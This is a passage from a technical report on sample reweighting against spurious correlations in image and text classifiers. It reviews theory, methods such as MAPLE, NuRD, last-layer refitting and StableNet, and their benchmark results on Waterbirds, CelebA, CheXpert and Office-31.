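At a slope of 2 the boundary is at 0.45, far on the camel's side, where the weights are meant to put it. At a slope of 10 it is at 0.89, and at 100 it is at 0.99. Both photographs are already on the correct side, so a steeper slope always lowers the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing the slope. The boundary drifts to the midpoint, where it would have gone without weights.

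In higher dimensions, the midpoint becomes the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches this solution for any linear classifier on separable data. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain that weights do not affect it because a weight of 5 is equivalent to five copies of the same point, and copies do not change the widest gap.

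This can do harm because the maximum-margin classifier doesn't necessarily use the animal's shape. Suppose all 1,000 photographs have correct labels and 900 show the usual background. The network identifies the background perfectly but gets the shape wrong in 20% of photographs. It also has one private feature for each training photograph, equal to 1 for that photograph and 0 for every other image. These features represent the small details that let a large network memorise its training data.

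With shape and background coded as −1 and 1, the maximum-margin classifier has a coefficient of about 0.28 on shape and 0.67 on background. It classifies every training photograph correctly by using the private features to correct the remaining errors. New photographs have no private features, so the background always outweighs the shape and the classifier labels every new cow on sand a camel. Sample weights of 0.556 and 5 do not change this result.

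The network relies on the background because doing so requires less memorising. A rule based on background alone has 100 exceptions in the training data, while a rule based on the misread shapes has 200, and weighting the exceptions does not change these counts. Each exception needs a large coefficient on a private feature, and large coefficients make the margin smaller.

### What the experiments found

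Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) worked out this memorisation argument in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* and tested it on images. They used Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and CelebA, a set of faces in which hair colour is correlated with gender. They weighted each combination of label and shortcut by the inverse of its frequency, as the four-cell weights do, then increased the model's size.

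Larger models were more accurate on average but less accurate on the rare combinations of label and shortcut. On CelebA, the smallest network reached a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the combination where the model does worst) of 74.4%, although it misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group. The largest networks fitted all the training images, but their worst-group accuracy fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4%, while models with no training error reached at most 57.6%. In simulations, increasing model size no longer did harm once the shortcut was replaced with noise, which supports the explanation that the large models were using the shortcut.

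They also proved a result for a linear model with many noise features. If at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the shortcut, and the shortcut is much less noisy than the stable feature, the maximum-margin classifier's worst-group accuracy is at most one third. Under similar conditions, but with unlimited data, a weighted model without the noise features has a worst-group accuracy above three quarters. A larger model is therefore harmful only when the shortcut is both frequent and clear. In their simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

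Training time matters as well as size. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to separate cats from dogs for 1,000 passes through the data, with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the share of test images classified as dogs varied with the weights. By the end, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Taking the majority vote of nine runs as each model's answer, an average of 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% agreement among single runs that differed only in their random seed.

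The weights still had little influence when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could be perfect on new images. The networks still fitted the training set. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in BERT, a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases. People usually train BERT for three or four passes on such a task, but its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. In ordinary use, training may therefore stop while the weights still have an effect.

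Weights that change during training do not escape the problem in general. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study any method that assigns new weights at each step. For a linear model with squared loss, the step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,\big(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the current weight and $\eta$ the learning rate. Every step adds some combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. If there are more coefficients than samples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Any sequence of weights that brings the training error to zero must end there. In a small check with five handwritten zeros and a single one, ordinary training, fixed weights and weights that adapt to each group's loss all converged to the same model.

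They extend the result to very wide networks, provided each weight settles at a positive value. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, also cover weights that an algorithm optimises as part of the model. These theorems are close to the methods in this report but do not match them exactly, because StableNet computes a new weight each time an image appears, so its weights need not settle. None of the experiments above used weights that make features independent. StableNet also trains for only 30 or 60 passes, and its ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Byrd and Lipton found that networks with batch normalisation still responded to weights after 1,000 passes. Either the short training or the batch normalisation could help explain why StableNet's weights make a difference.

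### Stopping early and penalising the network

Early stopping keeps the slope from growing, so the boundary stays where the weights put it. It works in practice, but it is hard to know when to stop. When Byrd and Lipton tested weights that matched a shift in the test classes, the benefit appeared early in training and then faded. A source-domain validation set made up mostly of common samples would not show this, because average accuracy can keep rising while accuracy on rare samples falls.

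An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, has a similar effect and restored part of the weights' influence in the same experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, probably because it doesn't penalize large parameters. Byrd and Lipton object that the weights' influence now depends on the strength of the penalty, although the two should be unrelated. In the two-photograph example, the same weights put the boundary at 0.78 if the penalty holds the slope at 5, and at 0.45 if it holds the slope at 2.

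The penalty has to be strong, because Zhai and colleagues prove for regression that if regularisation is too weak to lower training performance noticeably, the final model stays close to the unweighted one. Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation improved the worst group in large models but reduced average accuracy. A developer who sets the penalty by average loss on source data may therefore choose one that is too weak. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for ordinary training, in which relying on a shortcut can lower the test loss when the test data come from the source domain.

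### Discarding samples

Subsampling removes common samples until the groups are equally large. In the memorisation example, it leaves 50 photographs of each combination. A rule based on shape now has only 40 exceptions, while one based on background still has 100. The maximum-margin classifier assigns a coefficient of about 0.6 to shape and zero to background, and it correctly classifies 80% of new photographs of every kind.

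On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got higher worst-group accuracy by discarding most of the training images than by weighting all of them. A large network trained on 3.4% of the images reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network trained with weights on all the images reached 74.4% and 88.7%.

This is compatible with the difference in effective sample size, which measures the variance of a weighted average. Balancing the cow photographs leaves an effective sample size of 360 with weighting and only 200 with subsampling, but this favors weighting only if the weights still influence the model. Zhai and colleagues' theorem for wide networks assumes positive weights, so it does not cover subsampling, which gives discarded samples a weight of zero.

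Learned weights can also guide subsampling when nobody has recorded the groups. One can keep each sample with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. For the balanced cow photographs, this keeps all 100 rare ones and about 100 of the 900 common ones. The selection must stay fixed throughout training, since redrawing it on every pass would eventually show the network all the samples. A single enormous weight would leave almost no samples, so the weights need a cap first. No experiment described here has tested this kind of subsampling with independence weights.

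### Changing the loss

Wang and colleagues locate the trouble in the exponential tail of cross-entropy and replace it. Their loss decreases like $1/\text{margin}^{\alpha}$ for large margins. With $\alpha=1$, the loss for the two photographs becomes

$$\frac{1}{cb}+\frac{9}{c(2-b)}.$$

The slope is now a common factor, so the best boundary is at $b=0.5$ however steep the slope becomes. For linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent provably converges to a direction that gives larger margins to samples with larger weights.

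They also analyse two classes that each form a cluster in a very high-dimensional space, where one class has $\tau$ times as many training samples as the other. When the classes are equally common at test time, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one point in eight. The error of their weighted classifier falls to zero with enough data if the rare class has a weight of about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. On CelebA and an imbalanced set of images, neural networks trained with the new loss were up to nine percentage points more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

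Cubing the weights causes a problem for stable learning. With weights of 0.556 for common photographs and 5 for rare ones, cubing makes each rare photograph count 729 times as much as a common one, so cows on sand and camels on grass make up 99% of the weighted data. A network too small to fit all the photographs would then learn the reverse shortcut, associating sand with cows and grass with camels. Combining this loss with uncubed independence weights is the safer experiment, but the theorem on test error does not cover that combination.

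### Choosing weights by their result

MAPLE, the method in *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022), chooses weights by checking what a network learns from them. It trains a network on the weighted samples, measures its performance on validation data with a criterion meant to expose shortcuts, adjusts the weights and starts again with a new network. Roughly, a training image gains weight if a gradient step on it would improve the validation result. MAPLE can also limit how many training samples have a nonzero weight, without making the network itself sparse.

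On Waterbirds and CelebA, the criterion was the average loss on the worst-fitted 20% of validation images.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Weights by group frequency | 87.4% | 83.3% |
| MAPLE | 91.7% | 88.0% |

MAPLE needed no group labels for the training images, although the benchmark supplies them for a small validation set. On CelebA, blond men's share of the total weight rose from under 1% to about 20%. Weights learned with a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds also worked for the larger ResNet-50, with worst-group accuracies of 91.2% and 91.6%.

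Zhou and colleagues argue that the method resists overfitting because it searches over weights, which are far fewer than a network's parameters. Their bound on the excess loss is

$$M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal W|/\delta)}{n_v}},$$

where $|\mathcal W|$ is the number of possible weightings, $n_v$ the number of validation samples, $1-\delta$ the probability that the bound holds and, for an average loss, $M$ the largest loss on one sample. Even if each weight can only be zero or one, nine training samples per validation sample give a bound of about $3.5M$, which is more than the loss can ever be. The bound therefore does not explain the result.

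The training schedule is a simpler explanation. Each network trained for only three passes on Waterbirds and one on CelebA, with an L2 penalty, so it probably never reached the stage where weights stop mattering. A user who took MAPLE's weights and trained for hundreds of passes without a penalty might well lose the benefit. The method also needs a lot of computation, since it trained 50 networks in turn for Waterbirds and 100 for CelebA. Limiting the number of samples cut the computing time on Waterbirds from 8.4 to 6.7 GPU hours.

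### What to log during training

Four numbers, recorded after every pass, separate most of these failures.

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size, for the whole data set and per batch | a steady fall, or a value near the number of rare samples |
| Largest weight, as a share of the total | one sample counts for several percent |
| Weighted dependence, measured with fresh random functions | no improvement on equal weights |
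| Training accuracy on rare samples | close to 100% while accuracy on held-out rare samples is low |

The effective sample size of each batch matters for methods like StableNet. A batch of 32 with one cow on sand and one camel on grass has an effective size of only 7.5 at full balance, so those two images dominate the update even if the average effective size over many batches is high. The largest weight should be reported separately because the effective sample size can stay high when one weight is extreme. If one of 1,000 photographs has a weight of 20 and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is still 735.

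Weighted dependence means little without the first two numbers, because giving a single photograph all the weight makes every weighted covariance zero. If dependence falls only when the effective sample size drops sharply, the remedy is a stronger penalty on the weights, fewer pairs of features to decorrelate, or more data.

For the fourth number, the rare samples are those that go against the suspected shortcut. If the shortcut hasn't been recorded, the 10% of samples with the largest weights can be used instead, as long as the weights are working. Some of these samples must stay out of training, because perfect training accuracy doesn't show whether the network learned the animal's shape or memorised the images.

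A more direct test is to train a second network with all weights equal to 1. If the weighted and unweighted networks agree on held-out rare samples as often as two unweighted networks trained with different random seeds, the weights have no detectable effect. Comparing the runs at several points in training shows when the effect disappears, which is the latest sensible point to stop.

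## Using a recorded confounder or group labels

Many of the problems in the last sections come from not knowing which features are shortcuts. If the data record the shortcut, the sample weights can be computed by counting examples before any network is trained. With a small balanced sample, it may be enough to train the network normally and then refit only its final layer on that sample.

### Weights from a recorded shortcut

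In the invented X-ray example, the diagnosis and the scanner both shape the image. With $v$ for the recorded scanner, the source distribution is

$$p(x,y,v)=p(v)\,p(y\mid v)\,p(x\mid y,v).$$

The shortcut works because $p(y\mid v)$ differs between scanners. To make label and scanner independent and leave everything else unchanged, one replaces $p(y\mid v)$ with the overall share $p(y)$. The weight is the ratio of the new term to the old one:

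$$w(y,v)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid v)}=\frac{p(y)\,p(v)}{p(y,v)}.$$

This is the earlier product formula with the label in place of the stable feature. Of the 2,000 patients, 30% have pneumonia.

| Scanner | Pneumonia | X-rays | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portable | yes | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |
| portable | no | 500 | 1.4 | 700 |
| fixed | yes | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| fixed | no | 900 | 0.78 | 700 |

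In the weighted data, 63% of patients with a shadow on the lung and 10% of those without one have pneumonia, whichever scanner took the image. Weights computed from the inputs alone could not achieve this. The weighting reduces the effective sample size moderately, to about 1,540. If another hospital had the opposite link, with pneumonia in 10% of portable scans and 50% of fixed ones, 63% of all its patients with a shadow would still have the disease, but only if the overall rate of pneumonia stayed at 30%. The overlap requirement is also much weaker here, because only the four combinations of label and scanner have to occur.

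The formula is wrong for the cow photographs, where the label depends on the animal's shape and one label in ten is a mistake. It would give weights of 0.61 and 2.78, which make label and background independent overall. But among cow-shaped animals, 66% of those on grass and 98% of those on sand would then be labelled "cow", so the background would predict the label in the opposite direction. Without labelling errors, the formula gives the earlier weights of 0.556 and 5.

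### Adding a penalty to the weights

A shortcut $v$ can be too complex for $p(y\mid v)$ to be estimated by counting samples. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the border of an image as $v$, since it shows the background but little of the animal or the lungs. They train a network to predict the label from the border alone and use its output as $p(y\mid v)$. If that network memorised its training data, it would give every observed label a probability near 1, and with classes of equal size all the weights would be nearly equal. They therefore compute each sample's weight with a model trained on other samples.

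Even perfect weights can fail when single features mix label and shortcut. In one of their simulations, the label $y$ is 0 or 1, and the shortcut $v$ is a normal variable with variance 1 and a mean of −0.5 or 0.5, depending on the label. The network sees only

$$x_1=y-v+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=y+v+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 9 in $x_1$ and 0.01 in $x_2$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ cancels the shortcut. But the best linear score on the weighted data relies mostly on $x_2$, because it is so much less noisy, and gives $y$ a coefficient of 0.24 and $v$ one of 0.15. In the test domain, the mean of $v$ is 0.9 for $y=0$ and −0.9 for $y=1$, and this score is right only about 46% of the time.

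Their method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), therefore also trains the representation $r(x)$, with the objective

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[\log p(y\mid r(x))\big]-\lambda\,I_w\big([y,r(x)];v\big).$$

The second term is the mutual information, in the weighted data, between the shortcut and the pair of label and representation. It is zero only if the shortcut is independent of that pair. A second classifier estimates this term during training, much as SRDO's classifier estimates a density ratio. Puli and colleagues prove that predicting from a representation with no such dependence is never worse than predicting from the overall label frequencies, however the link between label and shortcut changes. Among these representations, the one most informative about the label performs best under every such change.

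In the simulation, ordinary training reached 39% accuracy in the test domain and NuRD reached 58%. The best linear rule that cancels the shortcut reached 62%. In three image tasks, a link that held for 90% of the training images reversed at test time. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in these tasks.

| Task | Stand-in for the shortcut | Ordinary training | NuRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | most intense pixel | 10% | 75% |
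| Waterbirds | border of the photograph | 66% | 83% |
| Pneumonia, two X-ray collections | border of the X-ray | 37% | 61% |

The digits determine the label only 75% of the time, so NuRD did as well as any rule that ignores colour can. On Waterbirds, a network trained on balanced data reached 90%. The X-ray result is much weaker, probably in part because a scanner leaves traces all over the image and the border records only some of them. X-ray accuracy in the source domain fell from 89% to 75%. All these comparisons are with ordinary training, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from the penalty.

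*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) separates the two. It assumes a binary label and a binary shortcut recorded only for the training data, and uses the same weights. Its penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the representations of samples with and without the shortcut, after weighting the samples. MMD is the largest difference between two groups in the average of any function from a rich class.

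Weighting has to come before matching the groups. If 90% of the women in a data set have pneumonia and 10% of the men do, a good representation of pneumonia must differ between women and men. Forcing the two groups to match in the unweighted data would remove information about the disease. Once the weights give both groups the same rate of disease, the best predictor already satisfies the requirement that they match. If the label is a function of the representation and the MMD is at most $\tau$, the expected loss in any domain of the family exceeds the loss in the balanced distribution by less than $2\tau$.

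Their main test was close to this example. They removed healthy women from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, until sex predicted pneumonia for 90% of patients, and then tested on data where it did not.

| Training | AUC, no shift | AUC, link removed |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty only | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights and L2 penalty | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD penalty, unweighted | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

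The weights and the penalty each helped, and combining them worked best under the shift. The result for ordinary training, in the first row, is odd because a network that can use the shortcut should do well when the link still holds. Its standard error is above 0.06 in both columns, so the size of the combination's gain over ordinary training is uncertain. The combination's gain over weights alone, from 0.69 to 0.75, is based on five repetitions with much smaller standard errors.

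Makar and colleagues also offer a way to choose settings without target data. They discard every model whose weighted MMD on held-out source data differs significantly from zero, then pick the most accurate of the rest. In their experiments with bird photographs, this produced more robust models than choosing by accuracy alone. StableNet's users have no comparable test because they don't know which feature should be independent of the representation.

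### Refitting only the last layer

In all these methods the weights or penalties influence the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a much simpler procedure, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), for anyone with a small sample in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the source data.
2. Discard its final layer and compute the features of the balanced sample.
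3. Fit a logistic regression on those features, repeat this on ten random balanced subsets, and average the coefficients.

Despite its name, the procedure uses groups of equal size instead of sample weights, so its effect does not weaken when the final layer can fit every example. It also works with some mixed features. In the earlier example with $S+V$ and $S-V$, a penalty on the coefficients gave the prediction $0.70\,S+0.20\,V$ because $S-V$ varied little in the source data. In a balanced sample the two features vary equally, so the penalty shrinks both coefficients to 0.42 and the prediction becomes $0.83\,S$, with no contribution from the background.

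Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the procedure to measure what a network has learned. They trained networks on four image and two text data sets, with ordinary training and with methods designed to resist shortcuts. One of these methods, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst-fitted group and needs a group label for every training example. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the last layer changed these figures to 91.1% and 90%. After refitting, none of the specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points on any data set.

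So the ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds about as well as the robust one, but its final layer gave the background too much influence. The remedies from the last section also seem to have acted mainly on the final layer. Early stopping raised worst-group accuracy before refitting but made little difference afterwards. On CelebA, training without any L2 penalty gave the worst result before refitting and the best one after it.

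This weakens the case for learning weights and representation together. If ordinary features are good enough, the weights only have to correct the final layer, and can do so with fixed features, where the theory applies and balance does not have to be restored after every update. However, Izmailov and colleagues tested weights based on group or class size, not weights that make features independent, so their results do not directly test StableNet or DCDAN. Their comparison also favours refitting because it trains the last layer on validation images with group labels, which most of the other methods use only to choose settings. The sample can be small, though. The rarest group has 133 images in the Waterbirds validation set and 182 in CelebA's, so balanced samples contain at most 532 and 728 images.

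Pretraining explains much of the success. A ResNet-50 whose features were trained only on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, reached 88.2% on Waterbirds after its last layer was fitted to the balanced sample. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features. Larger pretrained networks did better still, reaching 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary training and refitting. Networks trained from random parameters were not competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images.

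*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) compared refitting the last layer with group DRO on six image data sets, using networks trained from scratch. Refitting gave lower accuracy on the minority groups on four data sets and higher accuracy on two. On Waterbirds, refitting reached 73.3% and group DRO 76.7%. Part of the problem is the mixing described earlier. Chew and Wang joined pictures of objects to handwritten digits that served as the shortcut, replaced one half of the image at a time, and measured how much the output changed. The object accounted for 70% of the effect after ordinary training, 82% after refitting, and 96% in a network trained without the shortcut.

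They traced the mixing to the layer that averages each feature over all positions in the image. Before averaging, a given position usually responded to either the object or the digit. They replaced the average with an attention module that learns which positions to count, and trained it on the balanced sample together with the final layer. This raised the object's share to 95%. The attention module did not help with coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels. Training the network with a loss designed to improve its features also raised performance, with or without the module. The case for joint learning now depends on whether some form of training can give much better features than ordinary training of the same network, which remains an open question.

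### Inferring the imbalance

If nobody has recorded the shortcut, one can try to infer which samples go against it. The class-conditional balancing of Zhao and colleagues can be read as an attempt to recover the weights $p(y)/p(y\mid v)$ without knowing $v$. Since $p(y)/p(y\mid v)=p(v)/p(v\mid y)$, these weights give every class the same distribution of the shortcut. The method looks for weights within each class $c$ that minimise

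$$\|\mu_c(w)-\bar\mu\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(C_c(w)+\bar C-2\big(\bar C^{1/2}C_c(w)\bar C^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $C_c$ are the weighted mean and covariance of the features in the class, and $\bar\mu$ and $\bar C$ are those of the whole data set. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussian distributions. The weights in each class sum to 1, which also balances the classes.

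The features must mostly reflect the shortcut. Matching the two classes in shape would give each mislabelled photograph nine times the weight of a correctly labelled one. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the first network on only part of the data (half for Waterbirds and CelebA), which makes the shortcut more dominant in its features, and add a loss that pulls samples of the same class together. A second network then learns from the weighted data. They cap the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight in a class at about 20 on these two data sets.

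The method uses no group labels for training or for choosing the final model. But the experiments that guide the choice of the cap and the size of the first training set compare settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. The Waterbirds validation set also shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water, so even plain validation accuracy penalises reliance on the background. CelebA's validation set is not balanced this way.

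*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds the exceptions by their position in the feature space of an ordinary network. A sample counts as a minority sample if it lies closer to the mean of another class than to that of its own. The method averages the minority and majority means of each class with equal weight, then learns to rescale and shift each feature so that samples move towards these corrected means. Finally, it trains a new classifier on equal numbers of minority and majority samples. These steps take seconds once the features have been extracted.

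The rule works only for strong shortcuts. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of samples and separates the classes $B$ times as widely as the stable feature does. In the model that Li and colleagues analyse, the method identifies the minority correctly if

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1.$$

$B$ must exceed 1.12 when agreement is 90%, and 2.24 when it is 60%. A mislabelled photograph also lies near the wrong average, so as a safeguard the new classifier uses a minority sample only if it is closest to its own class after the correction. The method needs no group labels, but it learns the correction on the validation set, so on Waterbirds it benefits from the same balance.

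Label errors are a serious problem for methods that look for samples with a large loss, because rare and mislabelled samples both have one. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes POTER, which avoids the loss but does need group labels for a validation set. From these it builds a reference sample made up mostly of the rare groups. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the training samples onto the reference samples of the same class, where the cost is the squared distance between pretrained features. The solution gives each training sample a number $f_i$, which shows how much the total cost would rise if that sample counted more, and the weight is

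$$w_i\propto e^{-f_i/\tau}.$$

If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", it is far from the reference images of waterbirds on land, so POTER gives it a small weight. With 30% of the training labels flipped, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 85.3% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on CelebA, compared with 52.2% and 54.8% for group DRO. The validation labels were all correct.

On the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land, with only 56 training images, had an average weight of 10.2, about half the 21.4 that inverse group frequency would give. Weights also varied widely within each group, and photographs of waterbirds with both land and water behind them had higher weights than those of waterbirds on open water.

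The table gives worst-group accuracy without added label errors. Li and colleagues list the figures for the last two rows.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional balancing | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% | none, except in tests of settings |
| Nearest class average | 91.1% | 84.3% | 79.5% | none |
| POTER | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% | validation set |
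| Last layer refitted | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | validation set |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | training and validation sets |

The five methods are within 2.5 points of each other on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the validation set is unbalanced, the methods that use group labels lead by three to six points. Results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, are hard to compare. The first method's paper divides the dataset into four groups and POTER's paper divides it into 16, and ordinary training scored from 57% to 67% across the three papers.

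On CheXpert, the nearest-average method raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, close to group DRO's 74.5%. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%.

### Choosing by the information available

- With nothing beyond inputs and labels, train an ordinary network and look at the samples that lie closest to another class's average. They may reveal a shortcut, labelling errors or simply difficult cases. Labels alone cannot show which feature is stable, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether these samples deserve more weight. If they do, nearest-average correction or class-conditional balancing is a cheap first attempt. Independence weights are an alternative when the shortcut is too weak for those methods, provided the tests for mixing and the logs described earlier look sound.

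- With a suspected but unrecorded shortcut, look for a part of the input that reflects it and not the label, such as the border, and use NuRD. Labelling the shortcut in a few hundred images is often a better use of time, because it makes refitting possible. For text, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes another option, in which a language model rewrites each text at test time to change only the shortcut. In a biography used to predict someone's occupation, for instance, it would change the names and pronouns that indicate gender.

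- With a recorded shortcut, tabulate it against the label. If both shape the input, use the weights $p(y)/p(y\mid v)$ with an independence penalty. If the label instead follows from the stable features and contains errors, balance those features against the shortcut without using the label. Subsampling is safer for a network that will fit all its training data, as long as the smallest group is not tiny. An empty cell calls for new data.

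- With a balanced sample, refit the last layer before trying anything more complicated, and keep some balanced images aside to test the result. If accuracy on them stays low, the features are probably at fault, and a better pretrained network is the first thing to try.

- With several source domains, it matters whether the rule linking stable features to labels is the same in all of them. If it is, invariant risk minimisation and related methods apply. If it varies, a single rule is too restrictive. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, fit one classifier per domain and use unlabelled images from the target to find the source domains that resemble it most in style, such as habitat in wildlife photographs. The prediction is a weighted average of those domains' classifiers. This assumes that domains with similar styles have similar rules, and it needs many of them. One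 term in the error bound is $(K/E)^{1/d}$ for the $K$ nearest of $E$ domains whose styles vary in $d$ ways. With $K=5$ and $d=4$, it falls only from 0.56 to 0.32 when the number of domains rises from 50 to 500.

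## What tests on shifted domains show

The published evidence that jointly learned weights help on a new domain comes mainly from image benchmarks from 2019 and 2021 and one later test on text. The image benchmarks were run on networks that are now old. The weighted networks scored higher than ordinary ones in nearly all of these tests. It is harder to tell whether the weights caused the improvement and, if so, whether they did it by removing a shortcut.

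### DCDAN on office objects

Moraffah and colleagues tested DCDAN on Office-31, which contains images of 31 kinds of office object from three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam photographs and digital SLR photographs. In each of the six tasks, a network trains on one domain and classifies images from another. Five of the competing methods also trained on unlabelled images from the target domain, while DCDAN and plain ResNet-50 did not. The table includes HAFN, the best of the five, which adapts the size of the feature vectors.

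| Task | ResNet-50 | HAFN | DCDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 69.7% | 82.9% | 81% |
| Amazon to SLR | 71.5% | 83.7% | 86% |
| SLR to Amazon | 63.1% | 69.7% | 69% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 61.4% | 68.1% | 70% |
| SLR to webcam | 97.6% | 98.1% | 99% |
| Webcam to SLR | 99.4% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average | 77.12% | 83.68% | 84.17% |

On a second benchmark, Office-Caltech, DCDAN averaged 93.17%, compared with 90.77% for ResNet-50 and 93.03% for DDC, the best competitor. DCDAN had the highest score outright on only one of the six tasks.

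These leads over the best competitors, 0.48 points on Office-31 and 0.14 on Office-Caltech, are too small to be good evidence that DCDAN is better. DCDAN's scores are whole percentages, so each could be off by up to half a point, and so could their average. Rounding errors usually cancel in part, but the typical error in an average of six rounded scores is about 0.12 points, nearly as large as the Office-Caltech lead.

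The results have no error bars either. An accuracy of 86% on the 498 SLR images has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of test images alone, not counting any variation between training runs. DCDAN's largest lead over HAFN, 2.3 points from Amazon to SLR, could therefore be due to chance. Still, it would be a good result for DCDAN just to match methods that had seen the target images, since it had not.

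The gain over ResNet-50 is much larger, averaging seven points and exceeding 14 on the shift from Amazon to SLR. Some of it may come from the search over settings, since the paper reports each method's best result. DCDAN has three settings that ResNet-50 lacks, and the values in the paper's sensitivity tests would make 252 combinations. If all of these were equally good and chance moved each score by about one point, the expected best score would be 2.8 points above the average.

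The source of the remaining gain is unclear. The sensitivity tests for $\lambda_1$, the coefficient of the balancing loss, start at 0.005 instead of zero, so they do not show what the same training achieves without balancing. The balancing loss also trains DCDAN's network directly, and may improve the features independently of the sample weights.

Office-31 is also a poor test for confounding. Amazon's product pictures tend to have plain backgrounds whatever the object, so the background is a weak predictor of the label. A network trained on these pictures probably struggles with webcam photographs because the photographs look unfamiliar, and reweighting the product pictures cannot add images of cluttered desks to the training set.

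### StableNet's four settings

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on a wider range of shifts. They used four data sets: PACS, with seven categories of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches); VLCS, with five categories from four collections of photographs; NICO, with 19 categories that each appear in ten contexts, such as "on grass" or "running"; and MNIST-M, with handwritten digits on patches of photographs. From these they built four settings:

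- In the classic setting, a network trains on three domains of similar size and is tested on the fourth.
- In the unbalanced setting, one of the three source domains supplies most of the images, for example in the ratio 5:1:1.
- In the unbalanced and flexible setting, the dominant domain and the target domain also differ from class to class. Dogs might appear mostly in photographs and horses mostly in cartoons.
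- The adversarial setting adds a misleading link to this. The background that dominates one class in training belongs to a different class in the test.

The table compares StableNet with plain ResNet-18 and the best competing method. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, JiGen adds a jigsaw puzzle to the training task, and DG-MMLD sorts images into domains by clustering.

| Setting and data | ResNet-18 | Best competitor | StableNet |
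|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, PACS | 79.90% | 85.15% (RSC) | 84.69% |
| Classic, VLCS | 72.48% | 76.18% (DG-MMLD) | 77.65% |
| Unbalanced 5:1:1, PACS | 72.93% | 76.06% (RSC) | 79.66% |
| Unbalanced 5:1:1, VLCS | 61.54% | 64.54% (JiGen) | 67.99% |
| Unbalanced and flexible, NICO | 51.71% | 57.59% (RSC) | 59.76% |

StableNet beat the plain network by five to eight points in every row. Each score is an average of three runs, reported without a measure of spread. In the unbalanced PACS test, the target sets had between 331 and 784 images, so the average over the four targets has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain a gain of 6.7 points. On classic PACS, StableNet scored 0.46 points below RSC, a difference too small to interpret, especially since RSC's score comes from its own paper, which used a different training procedure.

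The method's leads over its competitors are less certain than its gain over ResNet-18. For JiGen, DG-MMLD and RSC, Zhang and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may not suit the new unbalanced data. M-ADA reached only 50.46% on classic VLCS, 22 points below plain ResNet-18, which suggests that it was badly tuned.

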